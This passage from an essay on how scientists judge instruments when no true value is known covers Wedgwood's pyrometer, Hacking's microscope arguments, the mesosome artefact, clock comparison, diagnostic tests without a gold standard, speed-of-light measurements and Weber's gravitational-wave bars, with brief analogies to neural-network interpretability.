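| Soft iron | 23,665 | 3,902 and 3,988 | 2,700 to 2,900 |

The rivals' highest estimate for gold is about twice their lowest, but all of their estimates are far below the clay figure, and for iron the gap is enormous. A different conversion would not fix the clay scale. The second one in the notes' table lowers gold to 2,518°F but still leaves soft iron at 11,455°F.

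The clay scale also failed the simpler test of putting metals in the right order, which even a thermoscope should pass. Wedgwood found that copper melted at 27 clay degrees, silver at 28 and gold at 32, but copper actually melts at a higher temperature than either of the others. The melting points of copper and silver are about 220°F apart, so someone could discover that mistake without a thermometer by heating a piece of each side by side and seeing which melts first. Chang's critics-versus-rivals account does not need this failure of conformity, but the failure seems to me to count heavily against the clay scale, and it would have been a reason to distrust the scale even if no rival had existed.

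So the rivals' agreement was a reasonable basis for dropping the clay scale, even though nobody could show that any of them was right. Cooling times, the expansion of platinum and the melting of ice depend on different assumptions. If all those assumptions were badly wrong, some results would probably be far too high and others far too low, but for most metals they were within a factor of about two of each other. That agreement was much weaker than Pouillet's half a degree, and it gave little support to any particular number. For soft iron, for example, the two rival estimates were less than 100°F apart, but both were about 1,000°F too high.

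## The microscope

The makers of early thermometers could check them against how warm things felt. Microscopists can make a similar check only at low magnification, where the object is also visible to the naked eye. At higher magnification, the image contains details that nobody can check by eye. Dots in an image of a blood platelet may be part of the platelet, or they may be artefacts, which are features produced by the instrument or by the treatment of the specimen.

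People had plenty of reason to doubt early microscopes. A lens polished by random rubbing has a spherical surface, which focuses light from its edge and its centre at different points, so a point on the specimen becomes a smear. Red and blue light also focus at different distances. In 1800 the anatomist Xavier Bichat would not allow a microscope in his laboratory. The philosopher Ian Hacking thinks this ban was sensible at the time. He discusses such doubts in his essay "Do We See Through a Microscope?" (1981) and in *Microscopes*, a chapter of his book *Representing and Intervening* (1983). Biologists saw globules in living material that were artefacts, and in the 1860s they were still arguing about whether the globules were real.

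People trusted microscopes before they had a correct theory of how they work. Until Ernst Abbe worked out the physics in 1873, they assumed that a microscope bends light just as a magnifying glass does. Abbe showed that fine detail spreads light out at various angles, and that the image forms when this diffracted light interferes with the light that came straight through. Earlier microscopists had still been right about much of what they saw. Hacking gives a later example, the field emission microscope. Physicists first explained its pictures of ring-shaped molecules as shadows, then as diffraction, and believed the pictures throughout. He concludes that people need theory to make a microscope but not to use one.

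### Hacking's three arguments

Hacking advised philosophers to "don't just peer: interfere". A beginner cannot tell a speck of dust from a fruit fly's salivary gland until he has started dissecting a fly under the lens. A practised biologist can inject fluid into one particular part of a cell. She watches a fine glass needle jerk through the cell wall, and sees fluid ooze from its tip when she turns a screw large enough to hold in her fingers. The match between what she does and what she sees is good evidence that the image follows something in the specimen, at the place where it appears to be. It does not show that every detail of the image is right, or what the injected part does for the cell. Researchers who steer or ablate a neural network rely on the same kind of reasoning.

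Another of his arguments uses an object whose structure people already know. A manufacturer draws a large grid in pen and ink, with a letter in each square, shrinks it photographically and deposits metal on the result. The finished disc is barely visible to the naked eye, but almost any microscope shows the same squares and letters. The grid, a planted answer in this report's terms, supports the claim that microscopes show shapes correctly at that scale, at least for a hard metal object that stands out clearly. A living cell is soft, wet and mostly transparent, and the grid cannot show what drying or staining does to it.

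The argument from coincidence comes from Hacking's first experience in a laboratory. An electron microscope, which uses a beam of electrons instead of light, shows small dots called dense bodies in blood platelets. To test whether the electron beam produced them, the experimenters mounted slices of platelet on a lettered grid and took electron micrographs. They then applied a fluorescent stain to the slices that had striking patterns of dots and photographed them under a light microscope. The letters let them find the same part of the same cell again, and the dots were in the same places. Richard Skaer, who was teaching Hacking, had expected to prove that dense bodies were artefacts, but changed his mind within five minutes of examining the pictures.

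Passing electrons through a slice has almost nothing in common with making a dye fluoresce, so Hacking says it would be a "preposterous coincidence" if both processes kept producing the same false pattern. This is a strong reason to think the dots were in the slice. It doesn't establish what the dots are, which Hacking leaves to biochemistry, or whether they were in the living platelet. Both pictures were of the same slice, so any change made by cutting or mounting it would appear in both.

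### Van Fraassen's objection

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen held in *The Scientific Image* (1980) that accepting a scientific theory requires believing only its claims about things people can observe without instruments. He allowed that we see Jupiter's moons through a telescope, since an astronaut could go there and look. But nobody can shrink to the size of a paramecium, a single-celled pond creature, and look at one directly. Hacking replied with the grid argument, which relies on microscopists being able to shrink something they have already seen.

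Van Fraassen replied in 1985 that Hacking's argument was circular. Hacking trusts the microscope because the shrinking preserved the pattern, but part of the evidence that it did so is what the microscope shows. Two kinds of microscope may also agree about the dense bodies because people adjusted one until it matched the other. In *Constructive Empiricism Now* (2001), van Fraassen compares microscope images to rainbows, which he calls "public hallucinations": everyone can see a rainbow and a camera can record it, but no arch stands in the sky. When a tree is reflected in a pond, people can also look at the tree itself and study how tree, reflection and eye line up. With a paramecium, they can only assume that the creature and its image are related in a similar way. Van Fraassen does not deny that the paramecium exists, but he says that nothing in the science forces anyone to believe it does.

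Hacking's book already contained an answer to the charge of circularity. The letters appear under a dozen kinds of microscope that use unrelated physical processes, so the sceptic has to suppose that the shrinking ruined the grid and that every one of these instruments happens to show it intact. Hacking admits that such agreement is "not conclusive reason". He compares it to judging dark patches on a hot road. People who see the patches in the same place from several positions conclude that they are puddles and not a mirage, and are occasionally wrong.

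Whether people tuned two microscopes to match is a factual question about those instruments. In Skaer's case it seems unlikely, since he expected a mismatch. The grid argument is also less circular than it looks, because anyone can check the early stages of the shrinking by eye. The last stages still require an extrapolation, as Wedgwood's clay scale did, but here many independent instruments support it. Hacking concedes that none of this refutes van Fraassen's general position. But that position is little help to biologists, because it recommends the same suspension of belief about every structure too small to see, and they need to know which of those structures are artefacts.

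### The mesosome

Electron microscopes show much finer detail than light microscopes, but their specimens need more drastic preparation. The beam travels through a vacuum, in which liquid water evaporates at once. Dubochet (1987), in *Life, Liquids and Cryo-Electron Microscopy*, writes that for the first fifty years of electron microscopy, microscopists therefore removed all the water from biological specimens, and that their craft was mainly to do this without changing the structure too much. From 1958, the standard method for bacteria was to preserve the cells with the chemical osmium tetroxide, embed them in a solid, and cut very thin slices.

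The slices showed folded bags of membrane inside the cells. George Chapman and James Hillier had described them in 1953 as "peripheral bodies". Philip Fitz-James found one in the middle of a *Bacillus megaterium* cell in 1960 and called it a mesosome, or "middle body". Woutera van Iterson called them chondrioids because she thought they were the bacterial counterpart of mitochondria, the structures that supply energy in animal and plant cells. In 1965, Voelz wrote in *Formation and Structure of Mesosomes in Myxococcus xanthus* that they "seem to be ubiquitous in bacterial species", and listed several species as examples.

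Mesosomes also seemed to help explain how bacteria separate their copied DNA. In 1963 François Jacob, Sydney Brenner and François Cuzin proposed that bacterial DNA is attached to the cell membrane, and that the two copies move apart as the membrane grows between them. In slices of *Bacillus subtilis*, mesosomes often touched the region containing the DNA. Antoinette Ryter developed a model in which the mesosome holds the DNA to the membrane and splits in two when the cell divides. According to *The Bacterial Nucleoid*, a memoir by a member of the Amsterdam laboratory, van Iterson took such contacts as confirmation of the 1963 proposal. Mesosomes had thus been seen repeatedly in many species and had a plausible function, but neither fact could reveal a fault in the preparation.

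Freezing offered a way to prepare cells without the chemicals. In freeze-fracturing, a microscopist freezes living cells, cracks them open in a vacuum, coats the broken surface with metal and examines the metal copy. Nanninga began using the technique on *B. subtilis* in Amsterdam around 1967, as he recounts in *Molecular Cytology of 'Little Animals'* (2023). At first he accepted mesosomes as real. His *Structural Features of Mesosomes (Chondrioids) of Bacillus subtilis after Freeze-Etching* (1968) reported that fixing cells in osmium before freezing let him see how closely the mesosome was associated with the DNA.

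Between 1969 and 1973 Nanninga came to a different conclusion. Cells that he froze directly had no mesosomes, while cells that he fixed with osmium before freezing did. He froze, fractured and coated both in the same way, so the osmium had to be responsible for the difference. When he presented this at conferences, he met disbelief and sometimes "outspoken hostility". He ended his 1971 paper by saying only that "some care is needed" in drawing conclusions from chemically fixed cells, which he now says was softer than his real opinion.

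Another method supported him. In *Electron microscopy of frozen-hydrated bacteria*, Dubochet, McDowall and colleagues (1983) kept the water in the cells by freezing it into a glassy solid, then sliced the cells and imaged them without fixing, drying or staining. The knife damaged the slices badly, but the damage always followed the direction of the cut, so they could recognise it and allow for it. They confirmed that mesosomes were artefacts, which "appear in large numbers during osmium fixation".

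Later work on other cells suggests how a chemical could create such a structure. *Loose Morphology and High Dynamism of OSER Structures* (2021) repeatedly found convoluted membranes after chemical fixation, but never after freezing under high pressure. It proposes that fixation draws water out of a compartment without shrinking the membrane around it, so the membrane has to fold. Such artefacts can still carry information. *Diaphorin, a Polyketide Produced by a Bacterial Symbiont* (2022) compared *B. subtilis* cells grown with and without a toxic compound. The poisoned cells often contained mesosome-like folds, which were inconspicuous in the healthy cells, so the folds may indicate that something has damaged the membrane.

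### Whether robustness settled the matter

The episode became a test case for philosophers because microscopists had believed in mesosomes for about fifteen years because of images from several techniques. Nicolas Rasmussen argued in 1993 that robustness, the agreement of independent methods, had failed. According to *Defending Robustness* (Culp 1994), he argued that microscopists did not use robustness to decide between conflicting observations. He also thought their reasoning was circular, because they judged an experiment by its result. On this view, a preparation that shows mesosomes counts as good to someone who believes in them and bad to a sceptic.

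Sylvia Culp replied that Rasmussen had read too little of the literature. According to *Defending Robustness*, the more robust body of data ended up counting against the mesosome, and microscopists used robustness to reach their verdict and were justified in doing so. Hudson (1999), in *Mesosomes*, also rejected her account. He thinks microscopists used what he calls reliable process reasoning. They established that a way of preparing and viewing cells was reliable, and then believed what it showed.

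Nanninga's comparison fits Hudson's description better than Culp's, because he changed one step and saw the mesosomes appear and disappear, rather than counting up methods for and against them. That result alone does not show that osmium created the mesosomes, since it might have been protecting a delicate structure that freezing destroys. To decide between these explanations, he needed some reason to think that frozen cells stay close to their living state. Hans Moor and Kurt Mühlethaler had provided one in 1963, when they found that frozen yeast could go on growing after it thawed. This evidence does not depend on whether anyone sees a mesosome, so it offers a way out of Rasmussen's circle.

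However, researchers could not simply trust whatever the frozen cells showed. The region containing the DNA is sharp in chemically fixed cells, but in the 1983 frozen slices it was vague and about as dense as its surroundings. Nobody concluded that bacteria lack DNA, because genetics and other experiments had established that they have it. The mesosome had no comparable support from outside the electron microscope.

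Culp's side gains from evidence that does not rely on freezing. *Creation of artifactual internal membranes during fixation of Methanobacterium thermoautotrophicum* (1987) reports on a methane-producing microbe whose internal membranes biologists had suspected of a role in making methane. The microscopists prepared the cells in eight ways:

| Preparation | Internal membranes |
|---|---|
| 2.5% glutaraldehyde in phosphate buffer | Always |
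| 0.1% osmium tetroxide | Always |
| 0.5% glutaraldehyde with 2.5% formaldehyde | Always |
| 2.5% glutaraldehyde in cacodylate buffer | None |
| 1% osmium tetroxide in cacodylate buffer | None |
| Glutaraldehyde and osmium together | None |
| Freeze-fracture | None |
| Freeze-substitution | None |

Three of the preparations without membranes used chemicals and no freezing, so freezing damage cannot explain the missing membranes. The same concentration of glutaraldehyde gave opposite results in two different buffers. The preparations in the first three rows agree because they share a fault, and it took a different kind of preparation to reveal it. If robustness meant only that several preparations agree, those three rows would have been enough to establish a new organelle.

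### Repeating a preparation and changing it

A little probability explains why so many sightings of the mesosome counted for so little. Each new image should multiply the odds that the structure is real by

P(image if real) / P(image if artefact).

If osmium nearly always produces mesosomes in cells that have none, osmium-fixed cells will show mesosomes whether or not they are real. The likelihood ratio is then close to 1, so a hundred more micrographs of osmium-fixed cells barely change the odds that mesosomes are real. They show only that the procedure is repeatable. Suppose, for illustration, that frozen cells would show mesosomes 80 per cent of the time if they were real and 5 per cent of the time if they were not. A single frozen preparation without mesosomes would multiply the odds by 0.20/0.95, cutting them to about a fifth of their previous value. Retraining the same kind of sparse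 autoencoder from a new random seed is more like fixing another batch of cells in osmium than like freezing them.

Biologists still have to apply this lesson, because some bacteria do seem to have folded inner membranes. Afonso, Botting and colleagues froze cells of a drinking-water bacterium without chemical fixation and found mesosome-like folds in about 35 per cent of them (*Ultrastructure Analysis by Cryo-Electron Tomography Revealed Mesosomes in the Gram-negative Delftia acidovorans*, 2026). This doesn't show that the mesosomes once reported in *B. subtilis* were real, since those disappeared when microscopists left out the osmium. The evidence for the new folds is better because it doesn't depend on chemical fixation, and other groups have seen similar folds in frozen cells of other species. Afonso and colleagues also report that the folds looked alike in independent cultures of two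 strains. But they had suspended all of those cells in the same salt solution and frozen them in the same way, so changing either step would be a stronger test than growing another culture.

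## Clocks and diagnostic tests

Microscopists could see that several preparations agreed, but they couldn't calculate how much of the agreement came from a shared fault. Part of that calculation is possible for clocks and medical tests. Researchers can use the disagreements between instruments to estimate the size of each one's errors without knowing a true value, and the assumptions behind the estimate are easy to see.

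### Three clocks and no true time

A laboratory can test a clock only by comparing it with another clock, and the difference between their readings contains the errors of both. *A Method for Estimating the Frequency Stability of an Individual Oscillator* (Gray and Allan, 1974) showed how to separate those errors by adding a third clock. Engineers call this method the three-cornered hat.

Let the clocks read A = T + a, B = T + b and C = T + c, where T is the true time and a, b and c are the errors. Subtracting one reading from another removes T, so A − B = a − b. The variance of a quantity is its average squared distance from its mean, and for a difference it is

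var(A − B) = var(a) + var(b) − 2cov(a, b).

The last term is the covariance, which is positive if the two errors tend to rise and fall together and zero if they are independent. With independent errors, the three comparisons give

var(A − B) = var(a) + var(b)

var(A − C) = var(a) + var(c)

var(B − C) = var(b) + var(c).

Adding the first two lines and subtracting the third leaves 2var(a), so

var(a) = ½[var(A − B) + var(A − C) − var(B − C)].

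Suppose the differences A − B, A − C and B − C have variances of 5, 10 and 13. Clock A then has an error variance of ½(5 + 10 − 13) = 1, and the same method gives 4 for B and 9 for C. The laboratory now knows that A is the steadiest clock, and by how much, without knowing the true time.

Gray and Allan applied the formula to the clocks' rates, using half the average squared change between successive rate measurements as the variance. They tested the method on simulated clocks whose stability was known: seven ordinary caesium clocks and a better one, whose rate fluctuated about a tenth as much from day to day. Using only comparisons between pairs of clocks, the method gave an estimate very close to the better clock's true stability, even though all the other clocks were less stable.

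The method requires the clocks' errors to be independent. Gray and Allan didn't consider this a serious limitation, because a laboratory that cares enough about a clock to measure it has probably isolated it well.

### Clocks that err together

Suppose A and B stand in the same room and both respond to its temperature, so that their errors have a covariance of 1. Their true variances are still 1 and 4, but var(A − B) falls from 5 to 3. The formula now gives clock A a variance of ½(3 + 10 − 13) = 0, so A appears to be perfect. The table shows the results for other amounts of shared error.

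| Clock | True variance | Estimate, covariance 0.5 | Estimate, covariance 1 | Estimate, covariance 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| B | 4 | 3.5 | 3 | 2.5 |
| C | 9 | 9.5 | 10 | 10.5 |

The two clocks that err together look better than they are, and C, which errs on its own, looks worse. The last column includes a negative variance, which is impossible, so the laboratory would notice a problem. The figures in the column for 0.5 are also wrong, but they are all possible values, so they would not reveal the error.

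Negative variances turn up in practice. Chance can produce them when there are few measurements, but Tavella and Premoli, in *Characterization of Frequency Standard Instability by Estimation of Their Covariance Matrix*, found some that were unlikely to be due to chance. They compared three commercial caesium clocks in Turin once a day throughout 1987. The three-cornered hat gave sensible results over intervals of 1 to 10 days, but one of the variances was negative over 30, 60 and 100 days. Slow changes in the surroundings, which affect all the clocks in a building, have more time to act over months.

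If the three clocks are not assumed to be independent, the three equations have six unknowns, three variances and three covariances. Tavella and Premoli choose the solution with the least overall correlation that still gives possible variances. This is better than changing a minus sign to a plus, as some engineers had suggested, but other solutions fit equally well. When the ordinary method gives positive variances, theirs gives the same answer, so it would not correct the column for 0.5 either.

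A fourth clock helps more. Four clocks form six pairs but have only four variances, which leaves two equations to spare. With independent errors,

var(A − B) + var(C − D) = var(A − C) + var(B − D),

because each side adds up all four variances. If D has a variance of 16, both sides equal 30. A covariance of 1 between A and B lowers the left side to 28 and reveals that some clocks err together, though a shared error between C and D would have lowered it in exactly the same way.

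Comparing clocks cannot reveal an error they all share, no matter how many there are. If every clock is ten nanoseconds fast, or they all speed up and slow down together, the error cancels out of every difference between them, along with T. *Escape from Zanzibar* (Isaac, 2022) retells an old story about this. A retired sea captain fires a gun every day at noon by his watch, which he sets by the clock in the watchmaker's window. The watchmaker sets his clocks by the gun, so the two always agree, even though both could be an hour wrong.

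### What physics adds to comparison

The second is defined as the time taken by 9,192,631,770 cycles of the radiation from a particular transition in an undisturbed caesium atom. In every laboratory, magnetic fields, heat from the walls of the apparatus and collisions with other atoms disturb the atoms and change the frequency slightly. Gravity also changes it. General relativity predicts that a clock runs faster by about 1.1 parts in 10¹⁶ for each metre of height. At Gray and Allan's laboratory in Boulder, Colorado, some 1,650 metres above sea level, a clock therefore gains about 16 nanoseconds a day compared with one at sea level. All the clocks in the building gain the same amount, so comparing them with one another cannot reveal it.

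Physicists can nevertheless calculate the gain and subtract it. In the philosopher Eran Tal's account of atomic time, they model how much each known disturbance shifts a particular clock's frequency, correct for the shift, and state how uncertain the correction is. They can also vary some disturbances deliberately. For example, they can add atoms to the clock, which causes more collisions, and measure how the frequency changes. The list of separate uncertainties is called an uncertainty budget. If its entries are independent, the total uncertainty is the square root of the sum of their squares.

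Metrologists then test the uncertainty budgets by comparing clocks. According to Tal, these robustness tests verify that the uncertainties ascribed to different atomic clocks are compatible. If two clocks differ by much more than their budgets allow, at least one budget is too small or omits a source of error. If they agree, this supports both budgets but does not rule out errors that the clocks share.

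The models also depend on the assumption that the clocks measure the same thing, which Tal calls the common quantity assumption. Without it, a difference between the clocks would not count as an error. Jalloh (2024), in *Calibrating The Theory of Model Mediated Measurement*, objects that instruments could then agree with each other and with their models while the whole system was wrong. As an outside check, he proposes that two instruments can measure the same quantity only if their results have the same physical dimension, such as length or time. The check is sound but fairly weak. In Isaac's story, it would pass even if the captain fired the gun whenever he felt hungry, because the gun would still indicate a time of day.

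### Medical tests without a gold standard

A gold standard is a test that doctors accept as correct. When a disease has no gold standard, doctors face a problem like the one with the clocks, except that each reading is only positive or negative. A test's sensitivity, Se, is the probability that an infected person tests positive. Its specificity, Sp, is the probability that an uninfected person tests negative. Prevalence, p, is the share of people who are infected.

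If a doctor gives two tests to everyone in a population, the share who test positive on both is

P(both positive) = p·Se₁·Se₂ + (1 − p)(1 − Sp₁)(1 − Sp₂).

Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the tests are conditionally independent, meaning that among infected people, an error on one test doesn't change the probability of an error on the other, and the same is true among uninfected people. The results will still be correlated across the whole population, because infected people tend to test positive on both.

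Two tests have four possible combinations of results, and the four shares add up to 1, so the doctor learns three independent figures. But there are five unknowns: two sensitivities, two specificities and the prevalence. In 1980 the statisticians Siu Hui and Stephen Walter showed that a second population with a different prevalence solves the problem. If the tests are equally accurate in both populations, the second one adds three figures but only one unknown, its own prevalence.

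| Design | Independent figures | Unknowns |
|---|---|---|
| One test, one population | 1 | 3 |
| Two tests, one population | 3 | 5 |
| Two tests, two populations | 6 | 6 |
| Three tests, one population | 7 | 7 |

The data must supply at least as many independent figures as there are unknowns, but this does not guarantee an answer. If the two populations have the same prevalence, the second adds no new information. Even if prevalence differs, a second solution that swaps the infected and the uninfected fits equally well. Under it, a test with 80 per cent sensitivity and 90 per cent specificity becomes one with 10 and 20 per cent. Doctors exclude this solution by assuming that their tests do better than chance. Psychologists use related models for traits that they cannot observe directly. Rival explanations of a neural network can also fit the same evidence.

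The assumption that a test is equally accurate in both populations can fail, for example if the test detects severe infections more easily and one population consists of hospital patients. Allowing each test's sensitivity and specificity to differ between populations would leave ten unknowns to estimate from six figures.

Conditional independence fails when two tests tend to miss the same people, perhaps because both detect antibodies, which recently infected people have not yet made. Suppose two tests each detect 600 of 1,000 infected people and never give a false positive.

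| | Independent misses | Shared misses |
|---|---|---|
| Positive on both tests | 360 | 500 |
| Positive on the first only | 240 | 100 |
| Positive on the second only | 240 | 100 |
| Negative on both | 160 | 300 |
| Estimated sensitivity | 60% | 83% |
| Estimated number infected | 1,000 | 720 |

If neither test gives false positives, the estimated sensitivity of the first test is the share of the second test's positives that it also detects. If the tests miss people independently, this is 360/600, the correct 60 per cent. If the tests tend to miss the same people, it rises to 500/600, or 83 per cent, although neither test has improved. The estimated number of infected people is then 600 × 600/500 = 720, which leaves out 280 of the 300 people both tests missed.

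The Hui–Walter model goes wrong in the same way. If the true prevalence is 40 per cent in one population and 10 per cent in the other, its estimates are 28.8 and 7.2 per cent, with a sensitivity of 83 per cent for both tests. These values satisfy all six equations exactly, so the fit does not reveal the error. Adding a third population would not reveal it either if the tests shared their misses to the same degree there. With a true prevalence of 20 per cent in that population, the estimate would be 14.4 per cent and the fit would again be perfect. If the two tests always made the same mistakes, both would appear perfect under the model.

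A third test that works on a different principle could expose the fault. If its misses had nothing to do with antibodies, the first test would detect about 60 per cent of the people the third test identified, but 83 per cent of those the second identified. The two figures cannot both be the first test's sensitivity. Freezing exposed the mesosome as an artefact in much the same way.

### Errors that experimenters share

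Two clocks, or two blood tests, can share an error because of their surroundings or the way they work. Physicists can also introduce shared errors through the numbers they borrow and the results they expect. Robert Millikan's 1912 measurement of the charge of the electron was off by 0.6 per cent, or three standard deviations, because he used a wrong value for the viscosity of air. Anyone who repeated his experiment with that value would have made the same error.

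Henrion and Fischhoff (2002) used Millikan as an example in *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants*, first published in 1986. They examined how well physicists had estimated their own uncertainty by comparing older published values with later, better ones. Their surprise index is the share of older values that differ from the later ones by more than 2.3 of the stated standard deviations. It would be about 2 per cent if the stated uncertainties were right and the errors were normally distributed. It was 7 per cent for 306 estimates of particle properties. In seven other sets of 14 to 40 estimates each, it ranged from 7 to 57 per cent, with a median of 14.

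*The Expected Value of Information and the Probability of Surprise* (Hammitt and Shlyakhter, 1999) describes a formula that fits such records better than the normal distribution does. The formula treats the true standard deviation as larger than the stated one by a factor that varies from case to case. For physical measurements, this gives about a 25 per cent chance of an error of more than two stated standard deviations, compared with 5 per cent under the normal distribution. *Systematic errors in physical constants* (Youden, 1961) had already reported that when two laboratories measured the same constant, their results almost always differed by a large multiple of their estimated errors.

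Results can also agree too well. Henrion and Fischhoff mention a quantity in particle physics for which six measurements made before 1973 agreed reasonably well. Later, more accurate measurements consistently differed from the average of those six by about seven standard deviations, and nothing in the experimental procedures explained why.

The speed of light is a better-documented case. These are some of the values, in kilometres per second, that Isaac lists:

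| Year | Source | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1935 | Michelson, Pease and Pearson | 299,774 ± 6 |
| 1937 | Anderson | 299,771 ± 15 |
| 1940 | Hüttel | 299,771 ± 10 |
| 1941 | Anderson | 299,776 ± 14 |
| 1942 | Birge's recommended value | 299,776 ± 4 |
| 1947 | Essen | 299,793 ± 9 |
| 1949 | Aslakson | 299,792.4 ± 2.4 |
| 1950 | Bergstrand | 299,792.7 ± 0.25 |

The modern value for the speed of light is 299,792.458 km/s, about four of Raymond Birge's standard deviations above the value he recommended. *Scientific progress goes zig-zag* (2016) notes that the dip in measured values in the 1930s and 1940s led some physicists to suggest that the speed itself might be changing.

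The first four measurements are suspiciously close together. If their stated uncertainties are standard deviations and their errors were independent, they would agree this well only about 1 per cent of the time. In 1957 Birge reviewed a larger set of eight results, by six investigators using four methods, and found that they agreed about twice as well as they should have. He thought this happened because a new apparatus has many faults and at first gives numbers far from the accepted value. The investigator finds and corrects faults until the result is close to that value, then stops looking.

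Birge's explanation accounts well for the clustering, but it may not explain all of the error. If investigators had been pulled only part of the way towards 299,774, their results should have fallen, on average, between that number and the true one. However, none of the three later measurements is higher than 299,776. Either the pull was nearly complete or the experiments had other errors in the same direction.

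Birge had also contributed to the problem. He had suggested 299,776 ± 4 as early as 1934, and he calculated the ± 6 for the 1935 measurement by sorting nearly 3,000 observations into good and bad and taking the spread of only the good ones. The spread of all the observations is about 13, which would have put the modern value less than one and a half standard deviations from the measured one.

The correction came partly from people using radar to locate aircraft. During the Second World War, British engineers guiding bombers by radar found that the official speed of light produced systematic errors, which mostly disappeared when they used 299,787.6 km/s. Carl Aslakson found a similar discrepancy between distances measured by radar and by ground survey. After checking the equipment and calculations, he treated the speed of light as the unknown and got 299,792.4. Mary Jane Camplair of the US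 Army Map Service had separately worked out a correction that implied 299,792.3.

Isaac gives most of the credit to precision, meaning close agreement between repeated measurements with the same procedure. Precision can be assessed with statistics alone, without a theory of what might be wrong, and Aslakson's radar was precise enough to make the discrepancy hard to ignore. But high precision had also persuaded Birge to trust the 1935 value. Besides precision, Aslakson had distances that surveyors had measured on the ground without using the speed of light. The surveyors had no reason to aim at the accepted value.

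Physicists now often hide the result from themselves to prevent what Birge described, which was stopping corrections once the answer looked right. When the Muon g−2 experiment at Fermilab near Chicago measured the magnetism of the muon, a heavier relative of the electron, an outsider changed the rate of the experiment's digital clock by a small secret amount. Six groups then analysed the data separately, each with its own additional hidden shift. They removed their own shifts only after finalizing their results, and learned the clock's true rate only after comparing those results and deciding to publish. The groups therefore couldn't tell whether their answers looked right while they were still correcting them. An error in the apparatus could still affect all six results, since the groups relied on the same clock.

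## Gravitational-wave detectors

The builders of the first gravitational-wave detectors did not know whether any waves they could detect were reaching the Earth, whereas physicists who measured the speed of light with faulty apparatus at least knew that light has a speed. Gravitational waves are travelling distortions of space. General relativity predicts them when large masses accelerate, for example when two stars spiral into each other. A passing wave stretches an object in one direction and squeezes it in another. The wave's strength is measured as strain, h = ΔL/L, the change in an object's length divided by its length. *Bars and Measures* (Bartusiak, 2000) puts the strain from two black holes merging at the centre of our galaxy at about 10⁻¹⁸, which would change the length of a one-metre rod by a thousandth of the width of a proton.

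### Weber's bars

Joseph Weber of the University of Maryland tried to detect gravitational waves with solid aluminium cylinders about a metre and a half long, each hanging in a vacuum tank. A wave with a frequency of about 1,660 cycles per second would leave a cylinder ringing, and crystals on its surface would turn the ringing into a voltage. But a cylinder at room temperature always rings a little because its atoms are constantly moving. Weber therefore ran one cylinder in Maryland and another near Chicago, 1,000 kilometres away, and counted only the moments when both signals crossed a threshold within 0.44 seconds of each other. Physics Today's *Weber Reports 1660-Hz Gravitational Waves from Outer Space* (1969) reported 17 significant coincidences in 81 days.

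Some coincidences happen by chance. If the bars cross their thresholds r₁ and r₂ times a day, and a coincidence is any pair of crossings within a time τ of each other, chance produces about 2r₁r₂τ coincidences a day. With 100 crossings a day in each bar and τ = 0.44 seconds, chance produces about one coincidence every ten days. Weber measured the accidental rate by delaying one bar's signal and counting again. A wave moving at the speed of light passes both bars within a few thousandths of a second, so a long enough delay breaks up any real coincidences and leaves only accidental ones. The count fell, which suggested that some of the original coincidences were real.

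In 1970 Weber reported 311 coincidences in seven months that seemed to come from the centre of the galaxy. To be detectable from there, each event had to turn roughly the Sun's mass into gravitational waves. At one event a day, a rate Weber's group later reported, the galaxy would have lost more than three trillion times the Sun's mass over ten billion years, which is more than most estimates of its present mass. The events also peaked every 24 hours, when the galactic centre was overhead, but gravitational waves pass through the Earth, so there should have been a second peak when it was underfoot. After an audience member pointed this out, Weber reported peaks every 12 hours and explained that his group had folded the two halves of the day together. Neither problem was decisive, since nobody knew what sources of gravitational waves might exist.

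### Other groups find nothing

Several groups built detectors of their own. Bartusiak describes these searches:

| Group | Detector | Running time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tyson, Bell Laboratories | One bar of almost 4 tons | A month in 1972 | Nothing beyond noise |
| Garwin and Levine, IBM | One bar of 118 kg | A month in 1973 | One pulse, probably noise |
| Munich and Frascati | Two close copies of Weber's bars | 150 days, 1973–74 | No excess |
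| Drever, Glasgow | Two linked masses of about 270 kg each | Seven months | No signal |
| Tyson and Douglass | Two large bars | 440 days, 1979–81 | No signal |

Weber objected that most of these groups had not copied his design, particularly his placement of the sensors around the bar's waist. The Munich and Frascati groups had done so, and Kafka (1974), in *On the Evaluation of the Munich-Frascati Weber-Type Experiment*, used artificial pulses to estimate that their detectors were more sensitive to short pulses than Weber's. Yet Weber, in Physics Today's *Detection of gravity waves challenged*, named Munich and Frascati as the only other group to have seen a significant number of coincidences.

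He was replying to a letter in which Richard Garwin listed mistakes in the Maryland analysis. One concerned a comparison with David Douglass's detector at the University of Rochester. Lee and Weber (1974), in *Gravitational Radiation Detector Magnetic Tapes from Rochester and Maryland*, found 391 coincidences in seven days, against 338 expected by chance, but warned that Rochester had not verified the data. Garwin, apparently discussing the same result, put the excess at 2.6 standard deviations. Chance alone would produce an excess at least that large about once in 200 trials. Douglass then revealed that one laboratory kept Eastern Daylight Time and the other Greenwich Mean Time. Weber had matched records made four hours apart, so gravitational waves could not have caused the excess.

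Weber had accidentally run a null test on his own method, and it failed. A single excess of that size could have been chance. Weber replied that the corrected records showed an even larger excess, but this did little to help his case, because he had now found an excess whether or not the records could share a signal.

Garwin also showed how an honest search can produce a signal from noise. His colleague James Levine generated two streams of random numbers, divided them into 40 segments, and tried three thresholds for each stream, which gave nine combinations per segment. For each segment, he kept the combination that produced the most coincidences. The total was 258 more than the 1,811 expected by chance, an excess of about six standard deviations. Choosing the best of the nine combinations added only about one standard deviation per segment. But over 40 segments the excess grows by a factor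 of 40, while the standard deviation grows only by a factor of √40, so the combined excess is about 40/√40, or 6.3, standard deviations.

Weber denied adjusting his thresholds in this way. In 1976 he published nine days of data in which the excess persisted across a wide range of thresholds, at 2.1 to more than 4 standard deviations. Franklin (2010) notes in *Gravity Waves and Neutrinos* that nobody bothered to answer. Weber's analysis was a reasonable check on the thresholds, but it could not show whether the nine days were typical.

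Douglass had also found a programming error. Weber's computer processed the data in blocks of 1,000 intervals, each a tenth of a second long. If one bar crossed its threshold in the first or last interval of a block, the program counted a coincidence with the other bar's next crossing, whenever that came. According to Garwin, this error created nearly all the "real" coincidences on a four-day tape from June 1973. Weber corrected it but maintained that eight events a day remained. Garwin also objected that Weber's whole excess of coincidences fell within a single tenth of a second. Weber's electronic filter responded so slowly that a real pulse would have spread the coincidences over several intervals.

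### The experimenters' regress

The sociologist Harry Collins interviewed the physicists during this dispute and drew a general argument from it, which he called the experimenters' regress:

1. To find out whether detectable gravitational waves reach the Earth, physicists need a good detector.
2. A good detector is one that gives the correct result.
3. The correct result is a signal if detectable waves arrive, and no signal if they do not.
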